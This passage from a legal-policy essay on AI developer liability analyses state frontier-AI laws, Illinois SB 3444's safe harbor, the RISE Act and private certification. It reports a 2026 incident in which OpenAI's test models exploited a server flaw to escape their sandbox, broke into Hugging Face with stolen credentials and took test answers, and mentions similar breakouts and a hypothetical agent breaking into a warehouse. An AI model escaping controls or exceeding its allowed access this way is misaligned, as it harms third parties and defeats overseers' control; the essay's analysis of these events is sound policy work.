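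The owner might use the statute in that claim. Because these laws require developers to follow their frameworks, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework can also violate a safety statute, which can establish negligence. But the laws are aimed at catastrophes, so a judge may well decide that a $5 million loss is not the type of accident they were meant to prevent. Some judges may also hesitate to rely on a statute whose drafters did not want private suits.

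Making a company's promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as meeting baseline legal requirements, and reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. Keeping separate documents is not improper, but the one with legal force may be less ambitious, and a compliance defense would have to specify which one the developer must follow.

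### Who checks from outside

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report any material deviations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

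The audit should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it followed its framework. A similar audit could have helped the Sprint Fidelis patients, who never saw Medtronic's full specifications. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also mainly checks whether the company complied with its framework, so a careful auditor could approve a developer that set its danger threshold far too high and then followed it.

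Anthropic's policy also distinguishes procedure from substance. About once a year, the company commissions a review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." It plans to have outsiders examine the substance of its risk reports too, but requires this only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model is highly capable.

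When Anthropic brings in outside reviewers, its rules give them some independence. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. They receive a report with almost nothing removed, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic considers outside review an experiment, because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it.

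OpenAI commits to less, saying in its Frontier Governance Framework only that it "may" ask independent evaluators to help assess a risk or a safeguard. After the July 2026 accident, in which its models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved and publish their findings, along with the terms and scope of their work.

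Reviewers like these may notice problems that a compliance audit would miss, and their reports could help either side in a lawsuit. But they only assess and report, and neither company gives them the FDA's power to refuse a product.

Injured people will also have trouble learning what officials know. California's public records law doesn't cover incident reports or developers' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities might help a hacker. But these reports may lead to as few lawsuits as the FDA's undisclosed device reports did. A plaintiff may still be able to obtain a report after filing suit, but that helps only someone who already suspects the developer.

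### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI made the models less likely to refuse and left out the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models could install software through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet.

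According to OpenAI, the AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, they broke into its systems and took the answers from its database. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 of the agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's own test, according to KQED.

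According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and none of the incidents triggered California's law.

Suppose the attack had shut Hugging Face down for a week and destroyed $5 million worth of its customers' data. OpenAI might have shown that it had followed its frameworks, because they barely applied. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet put any model at that level. The loss would also have been far below the amounts that count as severe under either framework. OpenAI said that its board committee and advisory group would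 review the incident under the Preparedness Framework, so it may still conclude that it fell short.

The other companies' frameworks have the same mismatch. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers acts that make a global catastrophe substantially more likely, and losing $5 million worth of data falls far short of that. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against a misbehaving model before external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development, so it might not require them for a test like OpenAI's.

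A jury in a negligence case would want to hear about different facts. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which a model could use tools. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. In a new test that OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards went after off-limits systems 56% of the time. Under Hand's formula, these facts suggest a high probability of trouble and a precaution that already existed, though using it would have imposed some burden.

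OpenAI could answer that it designed that test with hindsight and that nobody had seen an attack like this before. The second point may be weaker than it sounds, because The Next Web refers to a breakout by OpenAI's agents that had gone on for months before the hack. If OpenAI knew about the breakout, the danger was easier to foresee. A jury would weigh all of this along with the framework under the default rule, but most of it would be irrelevant if the law made compliance a complete defense for any harm.

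A jury might not hear about OpenAI's later changes either, because courts often limit the use of repairs as evidence of earlier carelessness. In August the company wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." This suggests that the framework had not kept up with the models, which is a good reason not to treat compliance with it as proof of care.

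The state reporting rules had much the same gap. Jonathan Snow, an official in the California office that receives incident reports, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold." Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, and all but one of the kinds it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

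OpenAI's models got around its controls, and the company had designed the test to elicit hacking, not escape, so the last category arguably applied. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the three state laws would require a report. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and has since asked California for a tougher law. The system depends on the developer's willingness to disclose, and it worked in this case, perhaps because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

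### Frameworks as evidence in current lawsuits

The pending suits against AI developers are mostly about chatbots and suicide or violence, which the frameworks hardly address. In the Raine case, the parents are using OpenAI's testing plans against it, as Ruth Ann Wright's lawyers used the Wal-Mart manual. Proof that the company cut its tests short may help show carelessness, but under the Indiana court's reasoning the parents would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested longer.

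OpenAI could respond with records of the tests it did run. But as with Geistfeld's fire guard, evidence that it had checked whether the model would help with biological weapons would do little to show whether it had taken enough care with a suicidal teenager.

A framework should be more useful to the defense when the case involves a danger the framework covers. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the developer could show that it had tested for that risk, recorded the results and added safeguards before release. The plaintiffs could use the same document to show that the developer had foreseen the danger, and could ask why it set the threshold where it did. They could also compare the framework with earlier versions and with competitors' frameworks. A developer that had dropped a test its rivals still ran would have to explain why, as the tug company had to explain its missing radios.

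## Illinois SB 3444: protection for following one's own protocol

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that skips a test its rivals run may have to defend that choice to a jury. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have spared it from doing so after the worst disasters if it had published a safety protocol and followed it. The bill left the protocol's contents almost entirely to the developer. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the bill in February 2026 and described it as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The bill never reached a vote.

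### Which disasters the bill covers

SB 3444, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect any person or organization that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill sets no minimum revenue, so it would also protect a startup with no revenue that had done one large training run.

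The protection covers only "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled." The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

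Some very large disasters fall outside this definition. Suppose a gang uses a model to plan an ordinary bombing that kills 150 people. Explosives are not on the list of weapons, and the gang's role counts as human intervention, so the families could sue for negligence as usual. If the model had helped the gang make a nerve agent instead, the developer could claim protection. Similar lists make sense in laws that require safety plans, because they direct developers to the worst dangers, but the list in SB 3444 reduces developers' liability for those dangers.

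The bill also doesn't require the 100 victims to come from a single incident. A developer facing many suits over separate deaths could try to add the deaths together to reach the threshold, though a court might well refuse.

### What a developer would have to do

A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not define recklessness. In tort law, the term usually means ignoring a serious risk that is known, or obvious from known facts, when avoiding it would have taken little effort relative to the danger. A developer could be reckless if it discovered that its model can help design a nerve agent and released it anyway. It would have a better defense if it had never tested for this ability, unless its protocol promised the test.

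The bill's wording might also help developers. It defines critical harms as ones a model "caused or materially enabled," but it withholds protection only when the developer recklessly *caused* them. If a terrorist used the model to make a weapon, the developer could argue that it had enabled the attack without causing it. That argument might fail, because judges often treat careless enabling as a cause in ordinary tort cases.

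The protocol itself must contain a "high-level summary" of seven subjects:

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms
- its danger thresholds
- its safeguards and how it judges whether they work
- whether and how it will use outside assessors
- its cybersecurity, including protection against theft of the model
- how it will monitor a released model and respond to problems
- how it decides that a model's new risks call for more assessment

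These subjects are similar to those in existing frameworks, but the bill sets almost no standard for what a developer writes about them. A developer can address thresholds with an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take," and can state that it will use no outside assessors. A two-page protocol that promised one test, and a meeting of executives if the model did badly, could probably qualify.

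No clause in SB 3444 lets a judge or an official reject a protocol as inadequate. Under Ohio's data-security law, customers can argue that a company's program did not reasonably conform to a recognized standard, but people harmed by an AI model in Illinois could not have made that argument about a developer's protocol.

The developer must also have "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model. The developer has to describe its monitoring after release, but does not have to carry out that monitoring. Suppose a developer promises in its protocol that staff will review suspicious conversations about pathogens within a day. Six months after release, it moves those employees to another project, and nobody notices a user who spends three weeks working on anthrax. The developer has broken its protocol but keeps its protection unless a court finds it reckless.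 Wyeth, by contrast, was responsible for Phenergan's warnings for as long as it sold the drug. OpenAI itself expects safety to depend increasingly on safeguards in the real world, which would make the omission matter more for AI.

The bill also leaves developers free to change a protocol shortly before release. A company that was about to fail one of its own tests could drop the test, publish the revised protocol and follow it.

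When the developer releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that identifies the model, summarizes the assessment results and explains what the developer did about any risks. The developer may redact both the report and the protocol to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and nobody has to review the redactions. Families might obtain the full documents after suing, since whether a company followed its protocol is a question of fact. They would first have to survive a motion to dismiss, the stage at which the Sprint Fidelis patients lost.

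### Exemptions and substitutes

A developer would need neither the protocol nor the report if it does not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This exemption is sensible for a small update. It works somewhat like 510(k) clearance, which depends on a device's similarity to an older one. It is stricter because the older model must itself have been evaluated, but looser because the developer makes the comparison instead of an agency. The word "reasonably" would at least let a court question the developer's judgment, which few other parts of the bill allow.

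A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify through the European Union or the federal government. For the EU route, it must agree to the EU's safety and security requirements for advanced models, which come from codes of practice under Article 56 of the AI Act. Those requirements are more substantive than anything in SB 3444. But because the bill refers to agreeing to them, a developer that agreed and later fell short could argue that it still qualified.

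The federal route requires an agreement that gives an agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, helps it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lets the government release information about its evaluations of public models. Involving an outsider with expertise is a clear improvement on the basic version of the bill. However, the agency would not have to approve the model, and the developer would not have to wait for the results or fix what the agency found. The developer would have to certify the agreement to the state attorney general. Lying in the certificate would violate the act, but the bill contains no penalties.

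Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count. California had required large developers to publish and follow frameworks since January 2026, a month before Cunningham filed his bill. If Illinois courts accepted California's law as similar enough, those developers would have gained protection for doing what they already had to do. Michigan gave drug companies much the same protection for meeting existing requirements.

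The whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even if those requirements did not limit lawsuits. It is unclear what would then happen to a developer that had released a model while the act was in force.

### An attack that kills 120 people and one that kills 60

Suppose a developer tests whether its model will help someone make a nerve agent, but only in English. Its protocol promised only those tests, and it ran all of them and published the results. Its competitors test in a dozen languages, which costs little more. An attacker asks in a language other than English, gets useful instructions and releases the nerve agent in a Chicago train station, killing 120 people. Assume a jury would find the developer careless but not reckless.

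Under the default rule, the families could win by proving that a reasonable developer would have tested in other languages and that such testing would have prevented the attack. They would lose under SB 3444 because a chemical weapon killed more than 100 people and the developer had met every condition.

Now suppose the attack kills 60 people and seriously injures 20. Those 80 victims are too few for a critical harm, so the families can sue for negligence and the protocol is only evidence. At $10 million in damages per death, the developer could owe $600 million for the deaths in this smaller attack but would owe nothing for the larger one, which would have cost it $1.2 billion without the bill.

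Because the bill counts deaths and serious injuries together, the developer would also be protected if the second attack killed 60 people and seriously injured 40. In a close case, the company's lawyers would try to prove that more people had been seriously injured, while the families' lawyers would argue that some of the injuries were not serious.

A respectable reason to treat the largest losses differently is that no company can insure itself against unlimited liability. Nuclear power has had this problem for decades. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains that the federal Price-Anderson Act led to insurance pools that nuclear companies pay for, and that these pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Congress also created a fund when it limited suits over childhood vaccines. SB 3444 has neither a fund nor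 an insurance requirement, so the victims of the largest disasters would bear their own losses.

### OpenAI's support and the objections

OpenAI backed the bill that spring. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice praised the approach for reducing the risk of serious harm from advanced AI while still letting people and businesses use it (quoted from Wired in Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could create "friction without meaningfully improving safety." She wanted state laws that would lead toward a federal system.

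That is a decent argument for common publishing rules, since there is little point in a company writing a different framework for each state. It is a much weaker argument for limiting lawsuits, because a developer can publish the same protocol everywhere and still be liable for negligence. A liability shield in only one state also makes state laws less consistent.

The worry that candid frameworks help plaintiffs is a better argument for the bill. But a legislature could address that worry without barring the claim, for instance by limiting how plaintiffs may use a framework in court.

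Anthropic opposed the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This is an exaggeration, because the bill would not protect reckless developers or cover smaller disasters, but it is fairly accurate for a developer whose carelessness contributes to a critical harm.

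Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, which are typically liable regardless of fault. Courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to activities such as blasting. Whether it covers AI development is unsettled, so negligence is the fairer comparison. Even compared with negligence, the bill would have greatly reduced developers' liability.

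Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible." Weil objected that developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. He argued that they need the threat of liability to take those risks seriously. Weil was not reassured by the comparison with nuclear power, because scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, while there is no such agreement about AI. He argued that if the government took on the largest AI risks without comparable regulation, it would be giving up on reducing them.

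Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the result is better evidence of how hard the bill would be to pass than of what voters would think of it after reading it.

In May, OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer. She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept because the safe harbor was the purpose of the bill, and the publishing requirements were only conditions for receiving it. Still, the letter will make it awkward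 for OpenAI to support a similar provision elsewhere.

### SB 3261 and what became of both bills

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, had filed a rival bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), the day before Cunningham filed his. Anthropic supported her bill. As introduced, it would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Large chatbot providers would have needed a plan for risks to children.

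The main difference from SB 3444 is that developers had to write their plan so that, "if successfully implemented, it would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk." A separate clause barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. The attorney general could therefore have acted against a company that faithfully followed a bad plan. Developers also had to explain any redactions and keep the full documents for five years, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the redactions were reasonable.

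SB 3261 requires plans and incident reports covering a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress caused by a model, and it lets the attorney general seek up to $50,000 per violation from a chatbot provider. Munis reported that it would hold developers liable for such harm, but the text neither gives families a new right to damages nor takes away an existing one. After the nerve-agent attack in Chicago, families could still have sued for negligence whether 60 or 120 people had died, and the attorney general could have separately sought up to $1 million for each violation of SB 3261.

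By April, Cunningham had written to Politico about SB 3444, saying it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief," PPC Land reported. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no vote on the bill. It shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on May 22, returned the bill to its Assignments Committee.

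SB 3261 did not get out of committee in that form either. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) still listed it there in mid-May. By then Edly-Allen had moved to SB 315, the law on frameworks and audits that Illinois enacted in July. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes SB 315 as the product of talks among the main interested parties, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supported it. Even SB 3444's sponsor, Cunningham, ended up promoting a different approach. Capitol News Illinois reported that he led the senators who presented the wider package of AI bills.

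### The developer's choice in numbers

To see how much it matters whether a law tests the quality of a protocol, suppose a developer can choose between two protocols for a new model. The lax one costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of a disaster that does $2 billion of harm. The strict one costs $22 million and lowers that chance to 0.2%.

That makes the expected harm $20 million under the lax protocol and $4 million under the strict one. Adding the cost of each protocol brings the totals to $30 million and $26 million. The strict protocol is better for society as a whole because an extra $12 million spent on safety prevents $16 million of expected harm.

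Whether it is better for the developer depends on who pays for the disaster. The table shows the developer's own expected cost, assuming that it cares only about money and that courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | Lax protocol | Strict protocol | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | $30 million | $26 million | Strict |
| Any self-written protocol protects it | $10 million | $22 million | Lax |
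| Only the strict protocol protects it | $30 million | $22 million | Strict |
| Developer pays for all harm but has only $500 million in assets | $15 million | $23 million | Lax |

If the developer pays for all the harm, its total costs are the same as society's, and it chooses the strict protocol. If following any protocol protects it from liability, as SB 3444 nearly provides, it saves $12 million by choosing the lax one and leaves other people with $16 million more in expected losses. An even weaker protocol that cost $1 million would save it more.

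The exception for recklessness would probably not change this choice. The lax developer is negligent under Hand's formula, since the precaution's $12 million cost is less than the $16 million in expected harm it would prevent. But that cost is not trivial next to the harm, so a court would be unlikely to call the choice reckless, and SB 3444 would probably still protect the developer.

If only the strict protocol earns protection, the developer chooses it by a wider margin than when it pays for all the harm it causes. This is the strongest argument for a safe harbor, but someone has to be able to tell the strict protocol from the lax one, and SB 3444 gives no one that job. Disasters will also still happen 0.2% of the time, and victims will get no compensation unless the legislature creates a fund.

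If juries judged correctly, a negligence rule would produce the same $30 million and $22 million, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay. So a well-designed safe harbor mainly offers certainty. That could be valuable if juries often blame careful companies after a disaster, but in this example the safe harbor gives developers no extra reason to be careful.

### When the developer cannot pay

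Lawsuits alone also fail when the developer has only $500 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. Its expected payment is $5 million (1% of $500 million) under the lax protocol and $1 million under the strict one. The strict protocol costs $12 million more but reduces the expected payment by only $4 million, so the developer chooses the lax one even though the law makes it fully liable.

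Protecting only developers who follow the strict protocol would not be enough to make this developer choose it, because the strict protocol would cost it $22 million and the other would cost $15 million. With these numbers, a fully liable developer needs more than $1.5 billion in assets before the strict protocol becomes cheaper. If following the strict protocol also brings protection, that threshold falls to $1.2 billion.

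The largest developers have far more than that. In May 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. But any company would face the same problem if the disaster were big enough. At $10 million per death, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, which no developer could pay for.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. This could work in the example. An insurer covering the whole $2 billion might charge $20 million under the lax protocol and $4 million under the strict one, bringing the developer's total costs back to $30 million and $26 million. But the insurer has to be able to tell the protocols apart. If it charges every developer the same premium, the lax protocol is $12 million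 cheaper again. Insurers have little experience with AI disasters, although Bullock thinks a requirement would push them to estimate the risk realistically.

Fines would need to be much larger than those in the Illinois bills to replace tort liability as a deterrent. Under SB 3261, a developer that saved $12 million with an inadequate plan risked a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If fines were the only threat, the developer would have to incur more than a dozen maximum penalties before the inadequate plan cost more than it saved.

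The table leaves out reputation, a serious omission. A company whose model contributed to a massacre would probably lose customers, investors and staff, whatever the law said about damages. In the example, losing more than $1.5 billion to bad publicity would make the strict protocol worthwhile even with complete immunity, and $1.5 billion is less than 0.2% of the value of a $900 billion company. SB 3444 might therefore have changed the largest developers' behavior less than the table suggests. It would probably have mattered more for a smaller company, or for a danger that outsiders could not easily trace to a particular model. The device research suggests, though only indirectly, that liability still matters to firms with reputations to protect, because large firms seemed to respond when they lost a legal defense.

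### Vague promises

Supporters of a safe harbor can fairly reply that punishing a developer for breaking its framework also gives it a reason to write a weak one. A developer that promises to test every model in 12 languages and then misses one risks a penalty, and plaintiffs can show the jury the written promise. Promising "appropriate multilingual testing" is much safer. Developers already keep separate documents for legal compliance, which is consistent with this worry, but nobody has measured how much penalties or lawsuits change the wording of frameworks.

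The incentive to write vaguely is weaker under a penalty law than under a shield, though. Under a penalty law, a developer that writes vaguely avoids a fine but can still be sued for negligence, so it still has a reason to run the tests, whatever it promised. Under SB 3444, vague wording would make it easier for the developer to prove adherence and escape all damages for a critical harm. In the example, this would save a developer with the lax protocol $20 million in expected liability.

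The default rule can even reward developers for making specific promises. A developer that planned 12 tests can show a jury that it ran them, which is more convincing than arguing that it kept a promise to do "appropriate" testing. But the same detail hurts a developer that skipped a test, so the rule favors specific promises mainly from companies that expect to keep them.

Better drafting can also discourage vague plans. SB 3261, as introduced, required a plan to describe the developer's methods "in detail," and it required a yearly auditor to list every passage too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied. The developer would have chosen the auditor, who might have been lenient, and an unclear passage did not bring an automatic penalty. But the attorney general could have inspected the unredacted report, and a developer that left the same passage unclear for years would have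 had trouble claiming it was an oversight.

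## Rival AI proposals and what each asks in return for protection

SB 3444 would have let developers write their own safety protocols and judge their own compliance. Other proposals differ mostly in who sets the standard and who checks it. One would require only disclosure in return for protection, while others rely on private certifiers or a federal agency. Several bills offer no protection and would make developers easier to sue. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the federal bills and drafts described here.

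### The RISE Act: immunity for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would protect AI developers from claims over errors their products make when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client.

The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and safeguards. The specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including text hidden from users. The only redactions allowed in the specification are trade secrets unrelated to safety, and the developer must justify each one in writing. The developer must also tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and failures.

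In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the errors, and the act would preempt state claims over them. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI product to calculate drug doses, and the developer has disclosed that it sometimes misplaces the decimal point for small children. The doctor misses one of these errors, and a child is badly hurt. The parents could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if a cheap automatic check would have caught it. Under ordinary product liability law, they could argue that the developer should have added the check, because a warning does not usually excuse a danger that is easy to remove.

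The bill rests on the idea that professionals have a duty to understand their tools and need good information to do so. That makes sense for a lawyer who reads that a model invents court cases and then files its brief unchecked. But the injured person may never have heard of the model card, and the immunity isn't limited to suits by clients. If an engineer relies on a faulty AI calculation and a balcony falls on a pedestrian, the pedestrian could not sue the developer. Professionals who bear more liability may also avoid useful tools, which would defeat the bill's aim of bringing AI into their work.

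The RISE Act has one advantage over SB 3444: a court could reject a sloppy model card, because the card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers." SB 3444 gave judges no way to reject a weak protocol. But the RISE Act's requirement applies to the description rather than the product, so a developer that candidly published poor test results could still qualify. And if the whole industry's cards were thin, a thin card would be enough. Judge Learned Hand refused to let the tugboat industry set its own standard this way.

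After release, the developer must also update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the delay causes. So if it discovers such a failure on March 1 and a patient is injured on March 20, it keeps its immunity unless the patient can show recklessness or another exception. Because the deadline for failures runs from discovery, developers have a reason not to search thoroughly for them. Generic drug makers have had a similar incentive since *Mensing*.

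The act would not affect most of the pending chatbot suits. It would affect the warehouse owner's claim only if the agent was doing a professional's work for a client. The act was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

### Private certifiers

California's SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, would have let the state attorney general approve private outside organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported it, has since promoted similar certifiers under the name "independent verification organizations."

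Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, makes the fullest argument for this approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the proposal, a government commission would license several competing certifiers, each of which would write its own technical standards and audit its clients once a year. Joining would be voluntary for developers. A certified developer would have a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its certification.

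Under Ball's plan, people could still sue over harm from a developer's own use of its models, over ordinary accidents such as a fall at its offices, and under statutes such as consumer protection laws. One of Ball's examples is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Ball's plan would have let Hugging Face sue even if OpenAI had been certified.

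The warehouse case is harder to classify. The user gave the agent a harmless errand and the agent broke in on its own, so nobody misused it in the ordinary sense. The developer would probably argue that the user gave careless instructions or too much access. A legislature that adopted this plan would need to define misuse with AI agents in mind.

The nerve-agent attack in Chicago is clearly misuse, so the families would lose unless they could prove gross negligence or another exception. But unlike under SB 3444, an outside certifier could have required the developer to test in more than one language.

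### Should developers answer for misuse?

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks society handles the misuse of such basic technologies better through statutes and regulation. Ball also imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives people intelligence and begins selling it. If the seller were liable for everything buyers did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long. Almost any use of intelligence is foreseeable, so Ball doubts that foreseeability can limit a developer's liability.

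The comparison to telephone fraud is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but negligence law doesn't do that. The plaintiff also has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. A phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an ordinary one, whereas AI developers already train their models to refuse to help make nerve agents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to nuclear power instead. Nuclear operators can be liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Help with a chemical weapon seems closer to the nuclear case than to telephone fraud, although the fraud comparison may suit many smaller misuses.

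Ball also worries that under ordinary tort law, judges and jurors with no particular expertise in AI could set the first important standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China.

Jurors hear experts from both sides. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that negligence law can push AI companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. The device studies suggest that lawsuits mainly slow new products in the category being litigated, and only temporarily. But a frontier developer may have most of its business in one category, so Ball's concern is still reasonable.

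Ball is probably right that liability would be harder on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can always monitor it more closely, so a plaintiff could point to precautions that an open-weight developer cannot take. Ball thinks this would amount to strict liability, but it need not, because a court can count the lost benefits of open release as part of a precaution's burden. Jurors may still find it hard to give those benefits much weight after a disaster.

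Ball also objects that tort law compensates people inefficiently. By the paper's estimates, victims receive about half of the money that tort litigation awards, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine compensation program. But Ball's plan has no fund like the vaccine program's, and victims of misuse would receive nothing from a certified developer unless they could prove one of the exceptions.

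### How certifiers could be captured

Developers would choose their certifier, which would give certifiers a reason to go easy on them. The people best qualified to audit a frontier developer may have worked for one and may still own its stock. Ball suggests requiring them to sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from industry.

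The main safeguard in Ball's plan is that the government can revoke a certifier's license if it finds the certifier negligent, which ends the protection of every developer that relied on it. If one developer that used a lenient certifier causes a serious accident, the certifier's other clients could lose their safe harbor too, so developers have a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

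This is clever, but officials might hesitate to revoke a certifier's license. If one certifier served the three largest developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Disasters are also rare, so a lax certifier might attract clients for years before anyone noticed a problem. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by the number of incidents among their clients. That might work for common accidents but would be a poor measure of pandemic risk. A legislature would also have to decide whether revoking a license reopened claims over harm that had already happened. If it didn't, the people whose injuries exposed the bad certifier might be unable to sue.

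Fixed standards also become outdated quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy in 2026, and an annual audit could miss several new models. Ball partly addresses this by having certifiers assess the whole company rather than one model, and by letting them use AI to monitor compliance between audits. Outdated standards are less of a problem in negligence law, because courts consider what a reasonable developer would have done at the time. But their decision can come many years later, as it did for the Fosamax patients.

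Ball also offers weaker versions of the protection. The safe harbor could apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. SB 3444 did the opposite, protecting developers only in the largest disasters. Ball's version keeps the threat of liability for the most damaging carelessness, though a developer might not be able to pay for a disaster that large. Alternatively, a certified developer could receive a presumption against all tort claims, which injured people would have a chance to rebut.

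Later in 2025, Ball drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. One of its stated aims is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI. The draft is more favorable to judge-made law than the certification paper, although it would also set up a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations.

A 2026 federal policy framework, as summarized by The Fulcrum, adopts the idea that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and calls for Congress to avoid open-ended liability. In the summary, this protection does not depend on certification, so developers would get the protection Ball offered without undergoing an audit.

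### Government review and the depth-of-review test

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, uses the FDA's experience to argue that protection from tort claims should depend on the depth of an agency's review. On this view, preemption can be justified when the FDA closely examines a device before approving it, but not when the agency only finds that the device resembles an older one. The Supreme Court drew roughly this distinction in *Lohr* and *Riegel*.

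For AI, the test would make protection depend on what an agency had examined. Suppose the government tested whether a model would help with biological weapons, reviewed the safeguards, and had the power to stop the release. That could justify protecting the developer from a claim that it should have used different safeguards against biological weapons, but not from the warehouse owner's claim if nobody had tested whether the model would break into other companies' systems.

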